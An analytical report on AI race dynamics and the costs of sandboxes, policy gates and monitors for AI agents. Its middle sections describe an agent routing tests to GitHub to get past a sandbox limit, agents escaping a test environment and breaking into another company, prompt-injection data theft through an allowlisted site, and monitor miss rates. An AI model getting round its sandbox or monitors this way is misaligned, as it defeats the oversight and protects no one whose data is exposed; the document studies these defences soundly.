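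Safety can also fall behind when developers spend more on everything. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the odds that a developer avoids disaster improve with spending on safety but worsen as its system becomes more capable. If the developer multiplies both budgets by *c*, the odds change by a factor of:

*c*^(*α* − *θβ*)

Here *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that quadrupling a budget doubles its effect. Quadrupling both budgets then halves the odds of avoiding disaster if *θ* is 2, but raises them by about 41% if *θ* is 0.5. A company that devotes a fixed share of its spending to safety could therefore become less safe as its agents improve.

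### Accidents that hurt the whole industry

Companies also have a selfish reason for restraint if one company's accident could ruin them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a firm that moves ahead of it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm can race at full speed or "pace" by keeping its most advanced AI in step with safety knowledge.

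The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Let *α* be how quickly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* how quickly that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Pacing can last only if the danger is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and mutual racing can last only if the danger is no more than (1 − *g*)*α*. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is between those thresholds, either pattern can persist. Both firms would prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will race too.

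Carlsmith gives a simpler example with two countries. If one country rushes to build superintelligent AI, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If its competitor builds it first, the chance is 60%, and if both hold back, it is 10%. A country that expects its competitor to rush has a reason to rush too. If it expects restraint, it does better by holding back, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. But a country that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush in either case.

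This reasoning applies to few of the accidents that agents cause today. When an agent deletes a customer's database, the company that built it may lose the customer to a rival, but the rest of the industry carries on. A shared danger doesn't always produce restraint either. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that with enough competitors, firms race towards human-level AI even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Fear of a shared disaster restrains a company only if its own decision changes the risk appreciably, which is more likely with two competitors than with ten.

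Gan's model separates the effect of this externality among competitors from the attraction of winning. It measures risk as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Acting together, the three companies would accept another month's delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it would accept the delay only for a reduction of 0.0075. When it also considers its chance of commercial leadership, the required reduction rises to 0.083.

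These figures suggest that the prize matters more than the externality, but they depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 75% risk of catastrophe, the prize explains on average 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, but with a 25% risk it explains 44%. Gan also set the strength of the competition to make the companies put half their computing into research, so the model can't show that real companies race because of the prize.

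### Whether rivals copy good practice

Companies can copy one another's safety measures, which gives each a reason to let another pay for the development. Suppose a careful company develops a monitor, reduces the false positives and finds that customers tolerate the delay. Its rivals can adopt a similar design without repeating all the experiments. If they do, they bear the same running cost, so the careful company's disadvantage may be brief.

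Choi and colleagues find a similar temptation when companies decide whether to release a new system. If one company's release would show whether a similar system is safe, its competitor may wait and learn from the result. Competition can then make companies release later than would maximise their joint profits. This happens when testing before release is unreliable and the systems are similar enough for one to reveal a lot about the other. A strong advantage to releasing first has the opposite effect.

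A rival can copy a safety technique more easily than it can copy a decision to slow down, because slowing down means giving up what it gains by staying fast. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that rivals would slow down anyway. According to UChicago Harris's account of their work (2026), if one company commits convincingly to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. Participants in the race experiment likewise responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

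In Gan's model, the rivals' response is weaker. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all three together, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of computing to 35%. Risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the same limit bound all three. A small cut by one company may produce no response at all, and if the commercial prize is small enough, rivals speed up.

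Companies also have to see a rival's restraint to match it. Fudenberg and Koh find that a long delay between building a system and deploying it can make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. This helps explain why they and Armstrong and colleagues reach different conclusions about information. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut precautions in a single race, but when companies choose repeatedly, the same knowledge lets them respond to each other's restraint. Rivals can easily inspect a product's default sandbox, but they can't easily see how a company protects the agents it uses internally.

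Competitors could make copying more dependable through agreements. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a risky technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that developers form a jointly owned insurance company, through which they could police one another, share safety research and set minimum standards.

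### What the pessimistic result depends on

Competition reduces safety only if precautions make a product slower, less capable or more expensive. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers with similar capabilities keep safety high when there is little or no tradeoff between safety and performance. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe, though many buyers of AI agents can't judge safety so easily.

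For competition to keep safety spending low, the reward for being first also has to be large. When Gan makes arriving early half as decisive, the companies in the model cut capability research from 50% of their computing to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Race models therefore fit AI companies better than most builders of agents. A builder that releases a bookkeeping agent first gains no permanent advantage, because its customers can switch to a better one later. It may still neglect protections that mainly benefit people who aren't its customers, or drop ones that customers find irritating.

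Finally, the argument holds only if developers that cut corners usually escape punishment. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that customers discover a developer's unsafe practices and abandon its product. Suppose two developers divide a market in proportion to their speed, and skipping precautions makes one of them 50% faster. Its share rises from 50% to 60%. If it would lose the whole market on discovery, skipping precautions lowers its expected share once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six.

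Pessimists also expect developers to widely use protections that sacrifice almost no money or capability, so such use would not count against them. Stronger evidence would come from a protection that measurably slows agents or reduces the tasks they complete, and that neither the law nor customers demand. If one leading AI company dropped such a protection and its closest rivals kept theirs for a year or more, competition would be weaker than in these models. The prediction about risk compensation would be wrong if protections came to require much smaller sacrifices and companies neither widened their agents' access nor released new models sooner.

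## What sandboxes and restricted tools cost

Running an agent in a sandbox takes little extra computing or time. Developers lose more when the sandbox blocks a file, program or website that the task needs, because somebody then has to configure an exception or do the work by hand. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for this reason.

### How isolation works and what it slows down

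Programs access files, networks and devices through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in what separates the agent's code from the kernel of the machine it runs on.

- Operating-system rules: the kernel refuses certain requests from a particular program, such as writing outside the project folder. Claude Code's sandbox works this way on Mac and Linux.
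- Containers: each program gets its own view of the files and processes, but all containers on a machine share its kernel. As *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug therefore affects every one of them.
- gVisor: a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, intercepts the system calls. It doesn't support all of them, so according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) it runs fewer programs than Docker, the best-known container software.
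- Small virtual machines: Firecracker and similar systems give each agent a kernel of its own. Hostile code that takes over this kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists approximate start-up times for several of these designs. It notes that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so the last column of the table shows the total delay from starting a new sandbox for each of 30 commands.

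| Isolation | Start-up time | Delay for 30 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules (Sandlock) | 6 ms | 0.2 s |
| Operating-system rules (bubblewrap) | 30 ms | 0.9 s |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | 100 ms | 3 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 6 s |
| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | 300 ms | 9 s |

Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock, benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rough. The order also depends on the product. Kata Containers, which are also small virtual machines, start more slowly than Docker. A developer can avoid most of the delay by keeping one sandbox open for a whole session or starting from a saved snapshot. Snapshots cut a small virtual machine's start-up time to milliseconds, but *SpecBox* (2026) finds that connecting the agent's tools and files still takes time.

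Once a container is running, it slows most programs very little, except those that use the disk heavily, according to earlier research reviewed in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026). In Wang and Zheng's test, a database running in Docker handled only about 76% as many requests as it did without a container. But that test involved tens of thousands of tiny requests a second, while an agent spends most of its time waiting for its model. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond.

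*Airlock* (2026) measured whole tasks, comparing an existing sandbox with a stricter version that spreads the agent and its controls across two virtual machines. In both, model calls took more than 70% of the time. The effect on the user is therefore roughly:

total slowdown = share of time spent outside the model × slowdown of that share

If model calls take 70% of a task's time and a sandbox makes the other 30% of the work 20% slower, the whole task takes 6% longer. Faster models would raise that percentage, to about 9% if model calls took half as long.

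Sandboxes also use little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them took up 5% of a large server's memory.

The tasks that a sandbox blocks can easily cost more than all of this. In an earlier example, an agent completed tasks for $1.50 each, and a person charged $50 for each task the agent couldn't do. At those prices, a 6% slowdown would add no more than nine cents per task, even if the agent's entire cost rose with running time. A sandbox that blocked 2% of the tasks would add an average of about $1 per task, because a person would have to do the blocked ones.

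### One coding task, with and without a network

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade the library that handles payments in a web shop, fix whatever breaks, and submit the change for review. The agent's commands run in a sandbox with no network. The software that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, because the agent couldn't work without a connection to the model.

The agent can read and edit the code and run most of the existing tests. It can't download the new version of the library, read the publisher's upgrade guide, run the tests that contact the payment company's test server, or submit the change. It may produce a plausible upgrade based on the model's training, but a person has to download the new version and run the remaining tests to find out whether it works.

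The developer could download the library beforehand, but this helps only if they know everything the agent will need, including any other libraries the new version depends on. Preparing many tasks this way also takes a lot of storage. SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents, needs 6 TB for its ready-made environments. The sandboxes in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* share one image of about 1.1 GB, because the models install whatever else they need during the task.

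The usual compromise is an allowlist of sites that the sandbox may contact. With four entries, the agent can finish the upgrade, but each entry also brings back some of the danger.

| Step | Site to approve | What the exception reopens |
|---|---|---|
| Download the library | Package registry | The package may contain hostile code |
| Read the upgrade guide | Documentation site | The page may contain a prompt injection |
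| Test a payment | Payment company's test server | The agent may misuse the login key |
| Submit the change | Code-hosting site | The agent may publish private files |

An allowlist limits where an agent can send data but not what it does there. Anthropic discovered this with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the upload through because Anthropic's address was on the list. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant" that makes every function of the approved site available to an attacker. It fixed this case by rejecting any request to its servers that doesn't carry the sandbox's own login token.

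A developer can make the exceptions narrower in several ways, each of which takes some work to set up:

- Limit them by time. Wang and Zheng point out that installing packages requires a network but running the tests that follow usually doesn't, so the sandbox can cut the connection in between. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Mac and Linux, is making a similar change. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Sandboxing*, describes how it now downloads packages with network access and installs them without it. Its release notes still warn that sandboxing can't make untrusted software safe to run.
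- Limit them by action. A filter can allow the agent to read from a site but not to upload anything. For encrypted traffic, which is nearly all web traffic, the developer must first install a certificate that lets the filter read it.
- Keep passwords outside. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes sandboxes that give the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. A program outside the sandbox inserts the key only into requests to the approved site. The agent can't leak the key, though it can still make harmful requests with it.

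An agent may also find its own way around a restriction. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a virtual-machine product from inside Anthropic's cloud sandbox, which can't run virtual machines. The agent used its access to the code repository to run the tests on GitHub's servers instead. Willison got the results and admired the solution, but the tests had run outside the sandbox. A developer who measures only completed tasks would conclude that the sandbox hadn't limited what the agent could do.

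A closed network can protect data even when every other check fails. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a monitor looking for actions the user hadn't asked for would have found none. A sandbox that blocked the address or hid the folder with the passwords would have prevented the theft.

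### Who puts up with the setup

Many people who use coding agents may never have weighed these advantages against the trouble. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users and found that 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security wasn't worth the effort. Those who had never considered a sandbox hadn't rejected the idea, so an agent with one switched on by default could get them using it without having to persuade them. The survey was informal and relied on Prasakis's contacts and fellow students. A third of the participants worked in security, so sandboxes are probably less common among other users.

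The 33 people with experience of sandboxes complained mostly about the kind of work in the payment example. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting up all their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Only a few mentioned performance. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

Prasakis then checked whether five sandboxes could do 23 things that programmers take for granted, such as keeping installed packages after a restart. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, Prasakis's own product, could do 19, and the other three could do 12. Some of SideKernel's convenience comes with more risk. It automatically shares the current folder with the agent, which can then delete anything in it. It has no allowlist, so users must either block everything except Claude's servers or allow access to the whole internet.

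Stronger isolation caused other problems for Anthropic. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine and left only the code that the agent runs inside it, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault when this happened. It also moved out some locally installed tools, partly because updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them. Corporate customers objected that the virtual machine also blocked the software they use to watch for intruders. Anthropic lets them collect activity logs afterwards but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

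A sandbox can also save work. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside the sandbox. The time saved could easily make up for an hour of setup if the user would otherwise read each prompt, but a user who already skips the prompts saves no time.

Programmers faced a similar choice before agents became common. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, lets users choose which files and sites a program can reach. Its older rival, Node.js, long had no such controls but worked with far more existing software. In October 2026 Cloudflare bought Deno's developer, which will stop work on the Deno runtime after another year. Deno's creator, Ryan Dahl, explained, "Marginal performance or UX or security benefits are not enough." Programmers were unwilling to switch platforms for better isolation, but Node.js had meanwhile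 added some of it through its own permission system, which can only allow or block network access as a whole.

### Least privilege and policy gates

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach. The principle of least privilege goes further by limiting the agent to the access its current task requires. CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, illustrates the difference with an agent for a gym. The agent's developers had limited which part of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on.

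Some restrictions take away very little capability. Claude Cowork can open a folder as read-only, with full access, or in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. The last mode prevents accidental deletion, one of the most common accidents, and rarely gets in the way of an agent drafting a report. But an agent cleaning up a full disk can do nothing useful in that mode. Restrictions can also widen an agent's use. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live records.

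Choosing the right permissions is hard because nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will take. A policy gate postpones part of that choice until the agent proposes an action. A program outside the model then checks the action against a set of rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. Many products apply simple rules to the text of a command, such as always allowing commands that normally only display a file. Willison distrusts lists of approved commands because attackers have found ways to hide a harmful command inside an approved one.

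*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures how well a more careful gate works. In this design, a planner proposes an action, a gate with 17 rules judges it, an executor runs only what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval applies to one exact file and works once, so an agent can't get a harmless script approved and then swap it for another.

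Jing tested the design on 313 cases, of which 54 were legitimate actions. The others included openly dangerous commands, disguised attacks, tampering after approval and deliberate faults. The main results come from the legitimate actions and from 117 disguised attacks that could run.

| Protection | Disguised attacks allowed | Legitimate actions denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
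| Full gate | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The second row supports Willison's distrust of simple lists. The sandbox accounts for the final drop in attacks and for all six wrongly denied actions. The gate let the agent write to the project folder and a folder for temporary files, but the sandbox allowed writes only to the working folder, so it blocked actions the gate had just approved. Jing therefore attributes these denials to a mismatch between the two sets of rules rather than to excessive strictness, and recommends aligning them.

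The sample had only 54 legitimate actions, so the true rate of wrongful denials could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The rate is also per action, whereas users care about whole tasks. If denials were random, a task with five actions would have about a 45% chance of at least one. Denials caused by a mismatch are more likely to cluster, blocking every task that needs the temporary folder but not other tasks. This clustering makes them more irritating for some users but also easier to find and fix.

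The security figures also need caution. Jing calculated the 7.7% with a simplified model of the sandbox. When the attacks ran against the real one, 5 of 66 took effect, a similar rate, but they weren't the ones the model had predicted. All the tests ran on a single Windows computer. Jing also assumed that human reviewers approved every action the gate referred to them, so a deployment with attentive reviewers should do better.

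Asking the model to be careful disrupts less legitimate work but stops few attacks. In a smaller sample, Jing instructed Claude Opus 5 to seek approval before any dangerous action. The model carried out 29 of 30 legitimate actions, but it also let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks.

The gate uses no model tokens and initially adds only milliseconds of delay. It records every decision, and the delay can grow as that record gets longer. In the first version, finding a recent approval among 50,000 entries took 164 milliseconds. Jing expects a deployment that makes a few hundred decisions a day to accumulate that many entries within a month or two. A better search method reduced the time to under a millisecond.

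Results for other gates vary widely. With Progent, an agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks. Jing cites a better result for Task Shield: agents completed about 70% of the tasks in AgentDojo, while 2% of attacks succeeded. None of these numbers shows how much capability agents lose to tool restrictions in general, because Jing counted single actions and the others counted tasks, some of which the agent would have failed anyway. A developer has to test a policy on the work the agent will do.

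### Whether a sandbox is enough

All these figures assume that the sandbox works. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, weighs the arguments about that assumption after OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that agents in separate sandboxes used a shared store of software packages to leave instructions that changed what other agents did, and that a stronger sandbox around each agent wouldn't have prevented this.

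Green argues that email, workplace chat or shared documents could play the same role for agents that belong to different people. If a message can hijack an agent and make it pass the message on, its instructions could spread like a computer worm. Nobody has yet seen this happen outside a laboratory.

Security specialists disagree about how far the escape reflects a weakness in sandboxes themselves. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, passes on a warning that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain a current agent with strong hacking skills, because it has too many features to attack. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks that even an openly available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. If Ptacek is right, better engineering would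 help a lot, but if the warning is right, developers also need to give up features that ordinary virtual machines provide.

How much protection a developer needs depends on the agent. In *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's overview, Kingscote (2026) suggests that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a programmer's own machine. Testing a model's hacking abilities requires many layers of isolation and constant monitoring, probably custom-built. The modest overheads measured above are therefore a fair guide for many developers, but not for an AI company testing its most capable models.

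Closing the channels that Green describes would also have greater drawbacks than strengthening a sandbox's isolation. A shared package store supplies many sandboxes without giving them internet access, and replacing it with private copies would bring back the storage and preparation that it saved. The problem is harder for an office agent, because its user wants it to read and reply to other people's messages. A sandbox that prevented this would close the channel but also remove most of the reason for having the agent.

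## What monitoring costs

A sandbox that lets an agent publish changes to a shared code repository may also let it delete a colleague's work there. A monitor can block the deletion and allow the other changes by comparing each action with what the user asked for. This comparison usually requires another language model, and running one on every action can cost more than running the agent.

### A cheap check on everything

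Developers reduce this cost by monitoring in stages, so that an expensive check runs only on what a cheap one flags. The average cost is:

cost per action = first-stage cost + flag rate × second-stage cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives enough detail to test the formula. Constitutional classifiers are monitors that Anthropic trains to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one version, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and flags about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage makes up 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports.

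Most of the remaining cost therefore lies in the first stage. Halving the flag rate in this example would save 12%, while halving the price of the first stage would save 38%. An AI company can make that stage almost free by using a probe, a small classifier that reuses calculations the main model already makes while writing its answer. In a design from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe classifies the clear cases, and a language model checks only those whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and raises the cost. Builders who can reach a model only through its maker's servers can't add a probe, because they can't access the model's internal calculations.

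The second stage cannot catch a dangerous action that the first stage missed, so developers make the first stage oversensitive and rely on the second to clear the harmless actions that the first one flags.

### The monitor in Claude Code

The monitor that Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in March 2026 works this way, but it doesn't check many actions. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, and edits inside the project folder, which users can review through version control. The monitor checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

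Both stages run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons about the action before deciding. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing of the session. If a reasoned verdict cost five times as much as a one-word verdict, then at a flag rate of 8.5% the average cost would be 1 + 0.085 × 5, or about 1.4 times that of a one-word verdict.

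Anthropic tested the monitor on real actions by its employees' agents, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on simulated attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Cases tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The monitor missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions in the test, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic considers the 17% rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks,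 but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in one session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in *n* checked actions is:

1 − 0.996^*n*

The chance of at least one wrong block is about 8% in a session with 20 checked actions, 55% with 200, and 87% with 500. With the first stage alone, a user could expect about 17 wrong blocks in 200 actions, so few people would keep the monitor switched on.

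Users may also get a worse impression of the monitor than its error rate justifies. Suppose ten of every 10,000 checked actions are overeager. The monitor would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, and the user would not be able to notice the two overeager actions that got through until they did damage.

When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops and asks the user, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. At the average error rate, an agent would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. Three in a row could happen much sooner if the task depends on one step that the monitor keeps rejecting.

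Users can prevent some of these blocks by telling the monitor which websites, storage and internal services they trust. By default, it treats only the current code repository as trusted and applies more than twenty blocking rules, so a company with many internal services may have a lot to configure. Claude Code also suspends any broad permissions the user has already granted, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions bypass the monitor.

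Giving a monitor more to read doesn't always improve it. Anthropic gives its monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Adding those made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's actions, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

### OpenAI's 20% estimate

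OpenAI monitors its most capable models far more heavily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers. Inference computing is the computing used to run a model rather than train it.

This system also works in stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which become more sophisticated and use more computing power at each stage. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

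OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored its employees' use of leading models and its most advanced training runs. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring for all inference with tools. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this came at "significant compute cost".

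The 20% figure applies to only part of OpenAI's computing. If a company monitored a quarter of its inference at this rate, the overhead would be 5% of its total inference. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between kinds of training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, so monitoring customers' agents may cost more or less.

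Claude Code's monitor has to finish its check before the agent can act, but OpenAI's investigators can work while the agent carries on. OpenAI's monitoring therefore mainly uses computing and adds little delay, but OpenAI accepts that some damage may occur before anyone responds. A response after half an hour may be soon enough to interrupt a long training run that is going wrong, but not to save a file that the agent has already deleted.

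The estimate shows that a leading AI company will accept a large overhead on its most dangerous work. However, OpenAI expanded the monitoring weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, while it was holding back some of its training. It may accept less overhead for safety without the pressure of a recent accident.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Published overheads for other monitors range from almost nothing to several times the cost of the agent itself. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measures the overhead of filters meant to keep planted text out of an agent's long-term memory. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens used by two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and GuardAgent. The *AgentBouncer* paper compares its own monitor with an earlier one, AgentSentinel.

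| Protection | Calls to a language model | Added cost | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four memory filters together | One per message and one per retrieved memory | 4.5% more tokens | – |
| AgentBouncer | 7.8 per task | 38% more spending | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 and GuardAgent | One around every tool call | About 300% more tokens | – |
| AgentSentinel | 63.7 per task | 364% more spending | 356% |

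Most of the gap between AgentBouncer and AgentSentinel comes from the number of model calls. Each model call adds roughly 5–6% to the cost of a task in both systems, but AgentSentinel makes eight times as many. AgentBouncer avoids most model calls even though it checks every system call, including the many that a simple command makes in the background. An average programming task produced 28,167 system calls. A list of 60 preset rules settled about 97% of them, and AgentBouncer reused earlier decisions for nearly all the rest. According to *AgentBouncer*, asking the language model about every system call would have cost about $13 and taken 25 hours per task, instead of less than half a cent and 25 seconds.

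Cost also depends on how much text each call contains. Bhowmik's filters call a model once for every message and once for every memory the agent retrieves, but each call contains only that message or memory. A guard that rereads a long session before every action uses far more tokens. Two of Bhowmik's four filters add no tokens because they make no model calls. One searches messages for suspicious phrases, and the other checks who wrote them.

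Even a large increase in tokens may add little to the bill if the monitor costs much less per token than the agent. Llama Guard 3 and GuardAgent used similar numbers of tokens, but GuardAgent's would normally cost more because Le and colleagues ran it on the same model as the agent, while Llama Guard 3 has only eight billion parameters. A large percentage increase can also be a small sum when the agent itself is cheap. AgentBouncer added 38% to the cost, but this was only $0.0036 per task because the unprotected agent cost about a cent.

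That monitor's delay would matter much more than its price to someone waiting for the agent to finish. It added 47 seconds to a task that normally took one minute. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour did nothing else in that time, the delay would cost 78 cents, more than 200 times the added spending on the model. If the agent ran overnight, the delay would cost almost nothing. *AgentBouncer* calls the overhead acceptable for complex tasks that need little or no user interaction.

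The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Le and colleagues averaged token use over 286 programming tasks, including harmful ones that an agent should refuse. The agent used fewer tokens with their defence than without it, partly because it refused the harmful tasks sooner. Their count leaves out a model call that reviews each finished task, which they estimate uses about as many tokens as reading the whole session once more. The saving would probably disappear for a developer whose users rarely make harmful requests.

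Bhowmik avoids the problem by testing only harmless conversations, which make up nearly all of most agents' work. The test used 750 messages and 255 questions, and Bhowmik ran each version three times. None of the filters detectably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. But the filter that screened retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, though only three of those omissions turned a right answer into a wrong one. A builder who measured only accuracy would not notice that the agent regularly lacked information it should have had.

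Researchers can easily attribute a loss in accuracy to a protection when something else caused it. An earlier version of the same study reported that this filter reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the filtered and unfiltered agents had used different language models to answer, and that this difference accounted for 2.9 of those points. When both agents used the same model, the filter had no measurable effect.

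A protection that uses little computing may still block useful work. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. A simple rule-based filter added almost no computing and barely affected performance on difficult tasks, but it refused many ordinary requests. Methods that query the model several times cost the most to run.

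A more extreme example is AgentBouncer without its language model, which denied everything its preset rules didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its programming tasks. Adding the language model cost less than half a cent per task and raised completion to 73%, about the same as with no protection, but 11% of attacks then succeeded.

The same experiment shows that a monitor can make many mistakes without stopping much work if it blocks small enough operations. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but most of these calls still succeeded, and only 0.25% of calls failed. AgentSentinel intervened wrongly in 2.5% of calls, and all of those failed because it could only terminate the program. The agent usually recovered by trying again, and its task completion rate didn't fall.

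### How constitutional classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the clearest case of engineers reducing the computing costs and mistaken refusals of a monitor already in use. An early prototype resisted thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. By February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an improved version added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported a system that added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

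The new system began with a change that made monitoring more expensive. The old one had used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that judges the two together, which halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but cost 50% more. Two further changes then brought the cost down:

1. Anthropic introduced staging, newer classifiers and faster software. Together these reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage classifier and the software account for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the staging itself.
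2. It replaced the first-stage model with a probe and combined another probe with the classifier in the second stage. This reduced the cost by a further factor of about eight.

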